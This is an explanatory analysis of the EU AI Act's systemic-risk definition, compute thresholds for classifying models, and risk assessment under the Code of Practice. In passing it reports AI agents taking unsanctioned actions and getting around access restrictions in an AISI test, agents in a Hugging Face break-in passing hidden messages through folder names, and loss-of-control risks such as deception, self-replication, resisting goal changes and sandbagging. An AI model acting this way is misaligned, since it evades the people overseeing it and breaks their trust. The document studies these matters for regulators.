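**Wrong voting information.** Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit reported similar results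 on the website.

Suppose someone found similar error rates before a European election. The mistakes would clearly spread, because they would pass into every product built on the model, but their impact is arguable. A wrong deadline could cause many people to miss their chance to vote, and voting in European Parliament elections is a fundamental right. But someone would have to estimate how many voters ask a chatbot, believe the answer and don't vote as a result.

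The concern probably fails the specificity requirement. Hacker and colleagues cite a study of literature searches in which GPT-3.5 invented 40% of the references it supplied and the more advanced GPT-4 invented 29%. They also cite research in which larger models made fewer false statements. If better models make fewer mistakes, the mistakes are hardly specific to the best models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not capture this problem, which they consider a defect in the law. Deliberate manipulation is a separate matter, because a model trained to persuade may have an ability its predecessors lacked.

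The Medicare breach in Australia did little direct damage. A similar breach of one public portal in an EU country would not have a significant impact on the EU market, and it would not spread. That could change if the portal held the health records of an entire population and the agent copied them.

Specificity would depend on how the agent got in. A simple script can use a password that someone left in a public file, but discovering an unknown flaw and combining it with two others is much closer to what AISI measures in frontier models.

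An official with this case should look for the risk behind the incident, for example that agents built on a certain model tend to try to get around access restrictions. Thousands of businesses may use the model, and the next portal may control a water supply. The concern could then plausibly meet every part of the definition, but it needs evidence from more than one event. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents running on Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of runs, compared with one of the 79 runs by the six other models. The test used a single challenge, with a faulty prompt in some runs, so the result is suggestive at most.

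The comparison also raises a legal difficulty. If some of the other six models were about as capable as Mythos 5, the difference lies in how the models tend to behave, but Article 3(65) refers only to capabilities. The best reply is probably that a tendency to ignore restrictions becomes dangerous on a large scale only when the model is also good at breaking them.

### How specific is "specific"?

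On the strictest reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if weaker models cannot cause it at all. Very few risks would meet that test. Even an old chatbot can explain some chemistry, so the test would exclude help with weapons, even though Recital 110 explicitly mentions it.

Hacker and colleagues reject this reading because help with weapons is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess, even though weaker models pose it too. They conclude that specificity is a matter of degree, and that a risk is specific enough if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models.

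They also consider a much looser reading, in which producing text is itself a high-impact capability because advanced models can do it. False answers and ordinary bias would then qualify as systemic risks. They would welcome a more open formulation but expect regulators and courts to reject this reading. The Code of Practice and the AI Office's guidelines both treat high-impact capabilities as something more special, such as skill in cyberattack. The Act also links the term to benchmark performance and the amount of computation used in training, which would make little sense if producing text were enough.

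The reading by degree is the most convincing of these, but it is hard for an official to apply because nobody has said how large the difference must be. On AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed an average of six more steps than the next best model. That gap may be decisive if the last steps give control of the network, or modest if both models get stuck before doing real damage. To show the difference, a tester has to run older and newer models under the same conditions and with the same computing budget, because a provider's report on its latest model alone will not show it.

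Hacker and colleagues also apply the reading slightly unevenly. They accept large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, although the evidence linking it to model advancement is mixed. Some studies find that subtle bias increases with model size, while open bias can decrease. They also argue that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more, but this applies equally when someone asks for the date of an election. If wide use and trust can make a risk specific to advanced models, the case for treating wrong voting information as a systemic risk is stronger than they allow.

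### A class that moves with the frontier

Whether a model has high-impact capabilities depends on what the most advanced models can do, and those models change every few months. If "most advanced" means most advanced today, a model can stop qualifying because a competitor released a better one, even though its own users, abilities and potential for harm haven't changed.

Hacker and colleagues think this would reward neglect, because companies move their staff to newer products and older models receive fewer security updates just as the legal requirements on them weaken. They propose a fixed reference point, such as the best models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, with small upward adjustments over time. They acknowledge that the AI Office, in its guidelines, rejects a fixed level of high-impact capabilities.

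Their weakest argument is that a moving standard would make the Act's compute threshold almost pointless, because a provider whose model crossed the threshold could immediately prove that the model was not among the most advanced. But the threshold would still place the burden of proof on the provider, which would greatly help a regulator who has not seen the model.

The issue is most pressing for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In AISI's cyber tests, these models trail the best closed ones by some months. An open model that reaches the level of Mythos in 2027 may arrive when the best closed models are well ahead of it. It could easily be more dangerous than Mythos, since users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Under a moving standard, its provider could argue that its capabilities are no longer high-impact. A fixed standard would avoid this, but by 2028 it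 might cover dozens of ordinary models and leave a small AI Office with far more to supervise.

### No number of deaths or euros

Unlike some US state laws, Article 3(65) does not state how many people must be at risk or how much money must be at stake. The Commission therefore has to argue in each case that an impact is "significant", and a provider that disagrees can challenge this in court.

Engineers could design tests around a fixed numerical threshold for harm. However, the threshold would also make some concerns easier to dismiss, such as a manipulated election, whose harm cannot be measured in deaths and could only be guessed at in euros. Regulators would also have to decide how to account for probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as a certainty of ten deaths, and it would remain open to dispute whether the law should treat them alike.

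Annex XIII of the Act, which lists criteria for classifying models, presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act has no similar presumption for danger.

### Systemic risk in banking

The term comes from finance, where it has a different meaning. A bank that fails cannot repay the other banks that lent to it. Those banks sell assets to raise cash, prices fall, and institutions that never dealt with the failed bank lose money because they hold the same assets. Frightened customers then withdraw their deposits. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, whom Hacker and colleagues quote, described "successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets".

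A 1998 EU directive referred to systemic risk in payment systems. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the stability of the financial system. Article 2(c) of the board's founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. It adds that any type of bank, market or infrastructure can be systemically important "to some degree". A mid-sized clearing house that everyone depends on may matter more than a large bank with few connections.

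The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, while financial law looks at the connections between institutions, so the two can give opposite answers. Suppose 300 lenders use the same cheap, unremarkable model to judge borrowers, and it makes the same error at all of them in the same week. A financial regulator would recognise a systemic risk, but the concern would probably fail the AI Act's test because the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The reverse is true of a frontier model that helps one group design a pathogen, which meets the AI Act's definition without any chain of failing institutions.

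Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act neglects decades of research on how failures spread. They want regulators to consider groups of models that fail together, as well as models built into large platforms or public institutions. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports their argument. The agents picked up ideas from one another, and an assessment of one agent working alone would have missed much of what made them dangerous. But the agents also needed considerable hacking skill, a kind of capability the AI Act does cover.

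### The list in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, uses "systemic risk" without defining it. Article 34 instead lists four categories that the largest services must assess:

1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

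These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, regardless of how advanced their technology is. The DSA also does not require an impact on the market, although Hacker and colleagues point out that it has the same treaty basis as the AI Act's rules for models. A search engine that gives millions of people the wrong polling date clearly falls within the third category.

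For some time it was uncertain whether the DSA could apply to chatbots. In April 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* described a gap exposed by investigations into Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. The Commission could act against X for what Grok produced there, but not necessarily against Grok itself. The Commission then designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, when its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the designation threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the resulting duties apply to that search function.

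So OpenAI now has to consider wrong voting information under the DSA even if it is not a systemic risk under the AI Act. However, the DSA may not cover every case. ChatGPT can answer from what the model learned in training, without searching the web, and it is less clear that such an answer is part of the search function. A chatbot with fewer than 45 million users would not have these duties even if it made more mistakes.

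Some harms may fall outside both laws. The Next Web gives the example of a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, which is not a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it and not clearly a search risk under the DSA. It quotes Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who told Politico that the guidance was "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights".

The laws also overlap. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that models built into very large platforms and search engines whose providers already manage risks under the DSA meet the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A model's ability to find software flaws is a good candidate for that exception, because it has little to do with search results. An official should therefore rely on the AI Act for concerns about ChatGPT's hacking abilities,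 but start with the DSA for concerns about its answers on elections.

### For and against an open definition

The main argument for open wording is that legislators cannot foresee every danger. Few people drafting the Act would have listed, for example, agents that pass messages through the names of software folders. Article 3(65) can cover such a case if the underlying risk is large enough, and the Commission does not have to wait for Parliament to amend a list. Hacker and colleagues would open the definition further, judging systemic risk by the scale of the damage, harm to society beyond the sum of individual injuries, irreversibility, and how failures cascade through connected systems. A separate, explicit rule could then limit the heaviest duties to certain models, for instance to spare small companies. At present the Act mixes the question of what counts as systemic risk with the question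 of which models should carry the heaviest duties, and implies that only the most advanced models can endanger society.

Open wording also gives considerable power to whoever decides what it means. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that nobody can define or manage a risk without first deciding which interests deserve protection, so applying broad legal terms in practice involves choices about values. The article therefore examines who takes part in those choices. The same question arose during the drafting of the Code of Practice for AI models. According to Hacker and colleagues, both the large American providers and campaigners concerned about existential risk wanted the Code to concentrate on catastrophic dangers. The Code's list of risks that signatories must always assess leaves out discrimination.

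In *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA*, Karathanasis (2025) contrasts the AI Act's focus on a model's capabilities with the DSA's focus on platforms, and warns that the ambiguity can lead companies to over-assess risks at significant expense. A cautious provider may examine every conceivable harm under both laws. The same ambiguity can also give a less careful provider room to examine very little.

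The case for leaving the definition open is strongest for the kinds of harm, which change quickly and which Article 3(65) already describes broadly. It is weaker for the specificity requirement. That requirement is sensible, because without it the rules for frontier models could cover every complaint about software, including many that the DSA or the rules for high-risk uses handle better. But its meaning depends on a comparison with other models, and neither the definition nor the recitals set how large the difference must be. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty without new legislation by publishing worked examples, including concerns it would reject.

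## Deciding whether a model is covered

A provider has the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act only if its model is classified as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, even when a concern about the model fits the definition of systemic risk. Articles 51 and 52 govern this classification. In most cases it depends on how much computation was used to train the model, a figure that the provider knows and an official usually has to ask for.

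### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations on decimal numbers, and if it can produce text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

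A model can pass this test and still fall outside the Act's rules for models. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather are also excluded. In exceptional cases, a smaller model can qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

### The routes in Article 51

Under Article 51(1) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the strictest class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

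In principle, a model with high-impact capabilities is classed as having systemic risk however little computation was used to train it. Article 51 requires these capabilities to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but the guidelines leave the details to later legislation by the Commission, so there is no set test or passing score yet.

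According to the guidelines, only the computation thresholds trigger the duty to notify the Commission. A company that built a frontier model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have all the duties in Article 55 as soon as the model reached frontier-level capability, but it would not have to notify the Commission.

Hacker and colleagues read Article 51 more narrowly, arguing that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The Commission accepts that there may be exceptions but treats a model with such capabilities as covered until the provider proves otherwise. The Commission's reading seems more workable, because an authority that had to prove a systemic risk first would often need the access that classification is supposed to give it.

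### Notification and objections

Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. Providers reserve computing power long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before training starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two weeks begin then. If it is lower, the provider has to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life.

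*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers can be sufficiently certain whether a model will meet the threshold one to three weeks before the final training run. The study notes that a notification at this stage would provide little information about risk, since there is no trained model to test. It proposes a second report after training and a third when the model is final. The first notice would still help a small AI Office plan which experts it will need.

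The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe the method. The provider may add arguments that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It will usually use actual or forecast benchmark results to try to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model will use. A provider that contests its classification may therefore tell the regulator more than one that accepts it.

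The guidelines rule out safeguards as an argument, although the provider can cite them later when it shows how it complies with Article 55.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the objection. Before the Commission rejects an objection, the provider can see the draft decision, respond to it and consult the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. DLA Piper considers the presumption hard to rebut, since a company would have to show that certain abilities have not emerged and will not. This is true of a new model, but the provider of an ageing model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations has a much easier case, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification.

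### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, or the cost, time or energy as a substitute;
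- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end users.

Under the Annex, a model with 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have a high market impact. Market impact is only one of these criteria, and Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment, so reaching that number is not enough to classify the model. A popular bookkeeping assistant, for example, could have 10,000 business customers and rate low on every other criterion.

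Designating a model for its impact alone, as Article 51 allows, would also produce an odd result. The provider of a mediocre but popular model might have few systemic risks to assess, but its duties on cybersecurity and serious incidents would still apply in full.

Designation is most useful for specialised models that take little computation to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes it for ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper argues that it could help someone with certain stages of developing a biological weapon. Showing that ESM3 is a general-purpose model is probably harder. It performs many tasks within biology, but proteins are not text in the ordinary sense, and the guidelines treat models confined to a narrow set of tasks as outside the rules. If ESM3 is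 not a general-purpose model, the Commission cannot designate it, however serious the danger.

A designated provider has to comply from the moment the Commission informs it. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, giving detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, and it can ask again six months after each refusal. The Commission may also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can impose a fine.

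Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. National authorities could use the list to check whether Article 55 applies to a model, as could companies that build on it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The guidelines describe two methods. One starts from the design of the model and the amount of data:

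C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the way these models learn. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

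6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is well over the threshold.

This formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are divided into parts called experts and send each token through only a few of them. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active at a time, the estimate would be roughly 3.6 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. So a parameter count in a press release is not enough to classify a model.

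The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second, and U the share of that maximum the chips actually achieve. The last factor matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Take 10,000 chips that run for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds, at 40% of a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip:

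10⁴ × (5.184 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Providers may use either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin matters near the threshold, because a provider that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates so that an official can compare them. If the two results above described the same model, a 30% margin would put the first between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ and the second between about 1.5 and 2.7 × 10²⁵. These ranges barely overlap, so the official should ask whether the provider has left out a data centre or a later stage of training. The classification would not change, though, because both figures exceed the threshold.

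### Which computation counts

The threshold applies to cumulative computation. The provider has to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment, apart from several exceptions listed in the guidelines.

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and all later fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model, including adversarial testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
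| Training earlier models whose weights the provider merges into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns |
| Any other computation that directly adjusts the parameters | Failed experiments, and training separate models that only score the new one's answers |

For instance, if a company generates 100 practice solutions and trains its model on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100.

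The exception for parent models concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The new model's total includes the computation used to produce those outputs, unless they are public, but not the far greater computation used to train the parent. DLA Piper states that a distilled model's total must include the computation behind the original, but the guidelines' annex contradicts this. A company could therefore distil a frontier model into a small one that stays below the threshold and keeps much of the parent's ability. The Commission would then have to rely on the small model's actual capabilities, or designate it.

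Computation after release doesn't count toward the threshold either. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may get much of their ability from a source that the threshold covers only under a quite strained reading of its wording. Mythos Preview's results in AISI's cyber tests suggest that how dangerous a trained model is can depend on how much its user spends on running it.

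### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, a change meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the model above, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵.

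If a company modifies a model with systemic risk and doesn't know or can't estimate the compute used to train the original, its limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. For most frontier models, this is lower than the limit based on the original model's training compute, so companies have a reason to ask the original developer for that figure. A company that exceeds the limit becomes the provider of another model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission.

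DLA Piper's lawyers have seen fine-tuning on modest data sets materially change a model's abilities with far less than a third of the original computation. The one-third rule is even less suited to people who remove safeguards. If someone retrained the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and this took 1,000 hours on one of the chips in the example, it would use about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/8,000 of the limit. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, since the rule is only indicative, but the person responsible would have little reason to expect this.

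Different rules apply when the original developer modifies a model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, before and after release. An updated version therefore keeps its predecessor's classification even if it is considerably more capable.

### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the best-known case for the threshold, argues that training compute is the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, it can be quantified early, and outsiders can check it. The threshold also leaves out most small companies, since few can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations.

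Most alternatives to training compute as a criterion come too late, since a regulator can't run a hacking test on a model that doesn't exist yet. A company can also make its model do badly on a test on purpose. Cheating on compute is harder, because a company that trains with much less of it usually gets a weaker model.

Training compute correlates most strongly with a model's general ability to predict text. Erben and colleagues present data on 231 language models in which larger training runs go with better predictions. Compute is also a rough guide to average performance across many tasks. But it does not reliably predict performance on any single task, and regulators worry about particular abilities, such as breaking into a network. Two models trained with 4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations may differ greatly in their ability to do this if one company trained its model extensively on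 cybersecurity problems.

A further difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP in two years. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need 29 days for the first amount and about 19 hours for the second. An older estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was threefold a year, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, about a ninth of the threshold.

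How much gains in training efficiency undermine the threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger would have to fall steeply. But the Act's standard is relative to the most advanced models. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of shrinking their training runs, so the most advanced models have stayed above 10²⁵ floating-point operations. On this reading the threshold still works, but models with dangerous abilities fall outside the law as those abilities take less compute to produce.

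New evidence suggests that frontier models take less computation to train than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply notes that the statement leaves open whether Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, used more.

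Kaplan gave no lower bound, saying only that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. Most of them probably still exceed 10²⁵. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a developer that chose not to scale up could reduce the compute needed to train a model of today's frontier standard from 6 × 10²⁵ to the 10²⁵ threshold in about a year.

### Proposals to change or supplement the threshold

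Erben and colleagues advised the Commission in 2025 to raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a small authority to examine properly, and they considered many of the models above 10²⁵ too old to pose a systemic risk. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

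Kaplan's disclosure is a strong argument against a threshold of 10²⁶. At that level the presumption would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, and the Commission would have had to prove their capabilities individually. A threshold tied to the largest run has a similar weakness. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the computation behind Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. One run of that size would raise the threshold to 4.6 × 10²⁵ for everyone, and more efficient rivals could fall below it without becoming any less capable.

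CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects to any single-number threshold. It describes such thresholds as a significant shift away from the Act's original technologically neutral approach.

Other studies for the Joint Research Centre propose measures that could be used alongside compute. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, would measure capability directly. They combine scores on several benchmarks into one number, using a statistical technique called principal components analysis to find the weights that best capture what the benchmarks have in common. A model would have high-impact capabilities if it scored above a reference model chosen by the authority. This would identify efficient models that a compute threshold misses. However, most benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the best models,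 so Hobbhahn and colleagues want an update every six months. Ho and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a statistical method that places old and new benchmarks on a common scale even if no model has been tested on all of them. Neither method solves the problem of timing, because a model can't be tested until it exists.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes adding tests for specific dangers, such as cyberattack, so that classification would depend on both a capability trigger and a safety trigger. This approach comes closest to what security officials care about, but such benchmarks are still under development, according to the paper.

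*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes counting the people who directly interact with a model. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers with a few thousand users would not have to report, while millions of users could trigger additional oversight. The measure suits harms such as bias, which grow with use. It would help little with a hacking model restricted to 50 approved companies, as Mythos was in its early months.

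AI companies have suggested another measure for a different purpose. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to solve scientific problems and write code. A regulator that relied on pretraining loss alone would miss any hacking ability a model acquired during reinforcement learning.

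The best combination of these options is probably to keep 10²⁵ as an early trigger for notification and use capability tests to decide which models stay in the class. The Act already permits this. A low threshold brings in some harmless models, but their providers can object, whereas the Commission may never learn of a frontier model below the threshold.

### The position in December 2026

The threshold is still 10²⁵. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission is not known to have used this power.

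Nobody outside the Commission knows exactly how many models are covered. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models worldwide that had probably reached 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Of the 25 for which it gave a figure, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10²⁶. This count is a poor guide to how many models have duties now, because it is more than a year old, includes models whether or not anyone offered them in the EU, and includes many released before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028.

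Such counts involve a good deal of guesswork because many developers no longer publish the necessary details. Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵ and the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so an official who relied on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold.

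The Commission does not appear to have published the list that Article 52(6) requires. It mentioned neither a list nor any designation when it announced the start of enforcement, and Cornelißen reported that it declined in September to tell journalists which versions of the models were available in the EU. No designation has become public, nor has any provider's objection to its classification, though the Commission may have handled objections confidentially.

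The AI Office evidently has its own working list of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office, reports that the Office's first requests for information, in August, included additional questions about Article 55 for providers of these models. A national authority can ask the Office whether a particular model is in the class, but a hospital or power company that builds on the model has to ask the provider.

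## Identifying and rating the risks under the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but does not specify how. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a procedure. A provider that signs the chapter commits to identifying its model's risks, measuring them, comparing the results with limits it has set in advance, and reporting to the AI Office.

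The Code treats four dangers as systemic risks from the outset, so an official worried that a signatory's model could be used for hacking does not have to argue every element of Article 3(65) first. But according to the European Commission text, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

### Who has signed

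The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting expected this chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the full text.

When the European Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that leaves out a chapter has to show by other means that it complies with that chapter's duties.

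Providers can join the Code at any time, so an official should check the Commission's current list before relying on a company's commitments. The European Commission says that the signatories also meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, and that the taskforce's rules of procedure list its members.

### The four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code describes the four risks as follows:

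- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from "enabling" attacks or accidents. They include making it significantly easier for malicious people to design, acquire, release or use such weapons, or significantly increasing the harm they could do.
- Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model that improves itself or builds other models.
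- Cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by discovering flaws, writing the code that exploits them, or helping attackers reach more targets.
- Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

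The Code's description of manipulation emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot detect. But in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert influence had far less effect than open persuasion. The Code's wording covers both, but a provider that tested only for hidden manipulation could miss the stronger effect.

### Looking for further risks

A signatory also has to search for other systemic risks, starting with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, damage to democratic processes, the concentration of power, and risks to economic security and public mental health.

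The provider lists candidate risks, taking into account past incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models. It must also consider relevant information that the AI Office or the scientific panel sends it, so an official can raise a concern with a signatory without opening an investigation.

The provider then checks each candidate risk for three essential characteristics, which repeat the three conditions of Article 3(65). Six other characteristics strengthen the case for treating the risk as systemic, for example that the harm would spread quickly, would be hard to reverse, or could result from the actions of very few people.

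The provider must also look at where each risk comes from. The sources listed in the Code include capabilities, such as long-term planning, and tendencies, such as acting without regard for the law or "colluding" with other AI models. Mythos 5 broke rules in AISI's test far more often than other models did, but this is a tendency, and Article 3(65) mentions only capabilities. The Code partly resolves this difficulty because a tendency can be a source of systemic risk, though the risk itself must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

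A signatory may consider a possible systemic risk and then drop it, as could happen with the risk that a model gives wrong voting information. The signatory should consider this risk because democratic processes are on the list of examples and a tendency to produce misinformation is on the list of sources. It may then conclude that weaker models make the same mistakes and take the risk no further. But it has to describe to the AI Office how it searched for risks, and the Office can ask why it dropped this one.

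### From a scenario to a decision

Suppose a provider has to rate a new model's risk of cyber offence before releasing it. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The provider first writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. In one of them, five criminals with ordinary skills use the model to attack 40 hospitals that run the same patient-record software. They have to find an unknown flaw, write code that exploits it, move through each hospital's network and encrypt the records for ransom. Without the model they would probably fail at the first two steps, so the testers need to measure how far the criminals could get with it.

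The limits should already exist, because every signatory must approve a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework sets out risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A provider may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that every signatory must assess.

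In this example, a model reaches tier 2 when it completes the whole attack on a simulated hospital network, without human help, in 20% of attempts. Tier 3 starts at 50%. The provider's framework allows the release of a tier 2 model only if attempts to bypass its safeguards succeed less than 5% of the time.

For the next step, testing, the Code requires state-of-the-art methods and testers who are at least as good at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenario. The testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. With its filters off, the model completes the attack in 14 of 100 attempts.

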